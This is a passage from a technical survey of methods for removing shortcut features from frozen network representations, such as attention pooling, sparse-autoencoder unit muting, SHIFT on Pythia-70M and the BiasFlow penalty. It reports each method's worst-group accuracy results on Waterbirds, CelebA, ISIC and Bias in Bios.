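Chew and Wang traced the remaining dependence to average pooling. Before its last layer, a convolutional network has a grid of values for each feature, with one value per image region. Most individual values responded almost entirely to either the object or the digit. Average pooling then reduces each grid to one number, which mixes information about the two.

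Their method replaces this average with a weighted sum,

$$h_j=\sum_{r} a_{j,r}\,A_{j,r},$$

where $A_{j,r}$ is the value of feature $j$ in region $r$. Average pooling uses the same weight for every region. In the new method, a small attention module computes the weights $a_{j,r}$ separately for each image, so it can ignore the region with the digit wherever that is. Chew and Wang trained this module and the last layer on balanced data and kept all the convolutional layers fixed. This raised the core share to 95.2%.

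The table shows accuracy on all test images that contradict the shortcut. This measure differs from worst-group accuracy because it pools the minority groups. The networks started from random weights.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with digits | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
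| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

On the images with digits, the attention module raised the core share by 13.6 points over DFR but accuracy by only 3.4, so much of the dependence on the digit that remained after DFR hadn't been causing errors. Retraining the last convolutional layer together with the last layer involved more weights than the module but raised the core share only to 85.7%, so capacity alone doesn't explain the module's larger gain.

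Attention pooling needs the core and spurious features to be at least partly in different places. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, it did no better than DFR.

### Dropping coordinates or finding new ones

If a backbone stored information about the background in separate coordinates (the individual numbers in the feature vector), one could delete them. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds with three pretrained backbones that had not been trained on the dataset. Using masks that show which pixels belong to the bird, they scored each coordinate by how strongly it depended on an average bird pixel, minus how strongly it depended on an average background pixel. They kept only the highest-scoring coordinates.

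On a ResNet-50, keeping 100 of the 2,048 coordinates raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. On DINOv2, keeping 100 lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 left it almost unchanged. DINOv2 seems to have few coordinates that encode mainly the bird or mainly the background.

As a check, Darbinyan and colleagues randomly rotated the features before selecting coordinates. A rotation preserves all the information but mixes the coordinates. On the ResNet-50, selection after the rotation was at most about as accurate as using the full features, which shows that the information had been partly separated across the original coordinates.

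They then learned a better set of coordinates with a linear autoencoder. It maps the feature vector $z$ to three parts, $z_y$, $z_c$ and $z_n$, from which a second linear map reconstructs $z$. The loss has four terms:

- the error in predicting the class from $z_y$
- the error in predicting the background from $z_c$
- the reconstruction error
- a measure of statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$

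The remaining information can go into $z_n$. Darbinyan and colleagues repeated minority examples until all groups were equally common. Otherwise, class and background would be correlated, and the last term would penalise useful information. They then fitted a linear classifier on $z_y$ alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Features used | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
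| All original coordinates | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Selected original coordinates | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Class part $z_y$ | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 principal components of $z_y$ | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Reference: fitted on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Since a linear map can't add information, the improvement shows that the ResNet-50 and DINOv2 features mixed bird and background in a way that a linear map could mostly undo. Using the top 20 principal components of the original ResNet-50 features instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, which fits the assumption behind whitening that the background has high variance.

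The autoencoder needs group labels for the whole training set. Anyone with these labels could instead balance the groups and refit the last layer directly, and the bottom row suggests that this would work about as well or better. So the experiment is more useful for understanding the features than as a replacement for DFR.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also rewrites the features in new coordinates, but needs no labels for this step. It maps each feature vector to a larger set of units and back, with a penalty that keeps most units at zero for each input. This is meant to make each unit respond to a single recognisable property.

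Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a group that includes Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, used such units to remove a shortcut:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the frozen features of the training images.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for the spurious feature and compute each unit's correlation with it.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlation to zero.
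4. Convert the remaining units back into a feature vector and pass it to the original last layer.

The method leaves the backbone and the last layer unchanged. It works even if all the labelled images belong to one class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. At 25 images per group, it needs 50 labelled images, while DFR needs 100 because it uses all four groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

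| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | DFR, 100 images | Muting, 50 images | DFR, 800 images | Muting, 800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 51.6% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 45.6% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

On ISIC with a ResNet-50 and 50 labels, muting did much better than DFR, and adding labels made almost no difference to muting. This is probably because muting estimates only one correlation per unit, and 50 images are enough to find a unit that clearly tracks the patch, whereas DFR has to fit 2,048 weights. With 800 labels, the two methods did equally well on the ResNet-50, given that differences of one or two points are noise with only 100 test images per group.

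Muting is less effective on AlexNet, an older and simpler network. It performed worse than DFR on Waterbirds at every number of labels, and on ISIC only with 100 or more labels per group. This may be partly because muting can remove the spurious feature but can't increase the weight of a core feature to which the original last layer gave too little.

Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they muted more than 70% of the units, and took this as a sign that the separation is stable. The result could also mean that most units contribute little to the prediction.

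### Profession and gender in a frozen language model

Correlating units with the shortcut requires some examples that contradict it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method for datasets that have no such examples. Its experiment trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the task was to recognise profession or gender.

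The method, SHIFT, relies on human judgement:

1. Train sparse autoencoders at several layers of the language model and find the units with the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person look at texts that activate each unit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally refit the classifier on the same skewed data.

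Of the 67 units found in the first step, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its output matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
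| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Muting 55 of the model's own neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Fitted on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Refitting helped even though the data were still completely skewed, because the muted features no longer gave the classifier an easy way to use gender. The row for the model's own neurons shows a worse result than SHIFT, even though the researchers used gender labels to choose those neurons. This suggests that the language model's neurons mix gender with other information more than the autoencoder's units do.

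Later work improved on these numbers. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 90.2% accuracy for profession and 88.5% for the worst group without refitting, using autoencoders specialised for the dataset. Its method selects units using gender labels instead of human judgement, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the search for influential units with a sparse linear classifier. It matches or slightly beats SHIFT while using fewer units and much less computing time.

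Bias in Bios is probably too simple to show that sparse autoencoders are needed, because single words such as "she" or "his" reveal gender in these texts. Muting only the ten units attached to the word embeddings, before the language model has combined any words, gives 85.6% accuracy for profession and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and fitting a linear classifier on an early layer gives 93.7% and 89.2% without an autoencoder. A harder test would use a shortcut that depends on the meaning of whole passages and so could not be removed by deleting a list of words.

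### A later classifier can bring the shortcut back

Balancing the data, or adding up mixed features so that the background cancels, changes only how a classifier uses the frozen features. The features still encode the background, so another classifier later fitted on skewed data can rely on it again. In the two-feature example, the background's weight would return to 2.94.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) measured this on CelebA by freezing trained ResNet-18 backbones and fitting new last layers on the skewed training set. A backbone trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own last layer but only 40.7% with the new one, about the same as the 40.0% for a backbone with standard training. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO mainly finds a better last layer.

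Deng and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty while the backbone is trained. For each class $c$, let $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ be the mean feature vectors of men and women. With $C$ classes and $d$ features, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert_2^2}{d}.$$

The penalty needs gender labels during training and changes the backbone, so someone who receives only a finished network cannot use it. The table shows the results with and without the penalty.

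| Backbone | New last layer, skewed data | New last layer, balanced data | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.0% / 44.6% | 83.3% / 81.3% | 93.2% / 80.0% |
| Group DRO | 40.7% / 64.1% | 81.3% / 84.4% | 92.5% / 72.2% |

Across six training methods, a new last layer fitted on skewed data reached 37% to 45% worst-group accuracy without the penalty and 42% to 64% with it. The penalty made little difference when the new last layer was fitted on balanced data, so it matters mainly when a later user doesn't balance the groups.

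Gender remained predictable with 72.2% accuracy, compared with about 60% from always answering "female." The penalty only makes the group means equal, and groups with equal means can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their features spread. Deng and colleagues also point out that being able to predict gender from the features does not prove that the original classifier used it.

The protection was weaker when training continued on the whole network for 30 epochs, using the skewed data without balancing. Worst-group accuracy for group DRO fell from 86.3% to 42.6% without the penalty and from 88.0% to 44.4% with it. For a network repaired with DFR, accuracy fell to 43.7% without the penalty but only to 63.5% with it, though the 63.5% figure varied by 12.7 points between runs.

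The penalty also removed information about other attributes. Deng and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict these attributes from the frozen features. The last column shows the largest loss among the six training methods.

| Attribute | Correlation with gender | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 0.10 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 13.2 points |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9% | 82.5% | 9.9 points |
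| Young | 0.44 | 83.7% | 80.1% | 7.2 points |
| Heavy make-up | 0.68 | 85.5% | 70.2% | 20.8 points |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4% | 67.8% | 29.6 points |

Losses for lipstick and make-up are hard to avoid because these attributes are good evidence of gender. The losses for an open mouth and black hair are more surprising, since both are almost uncorrelated with gender in the data.

Whether the penalty helps on a new task also depends on how the backbone was trained. Deng and colleagues reused the backbones to recognise smiling, again with a last layer fitted on skewed data. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% with the backbone trained by group DRO, but lowered it by 0.8 to 3.4 points with those trained by three of the other methods.
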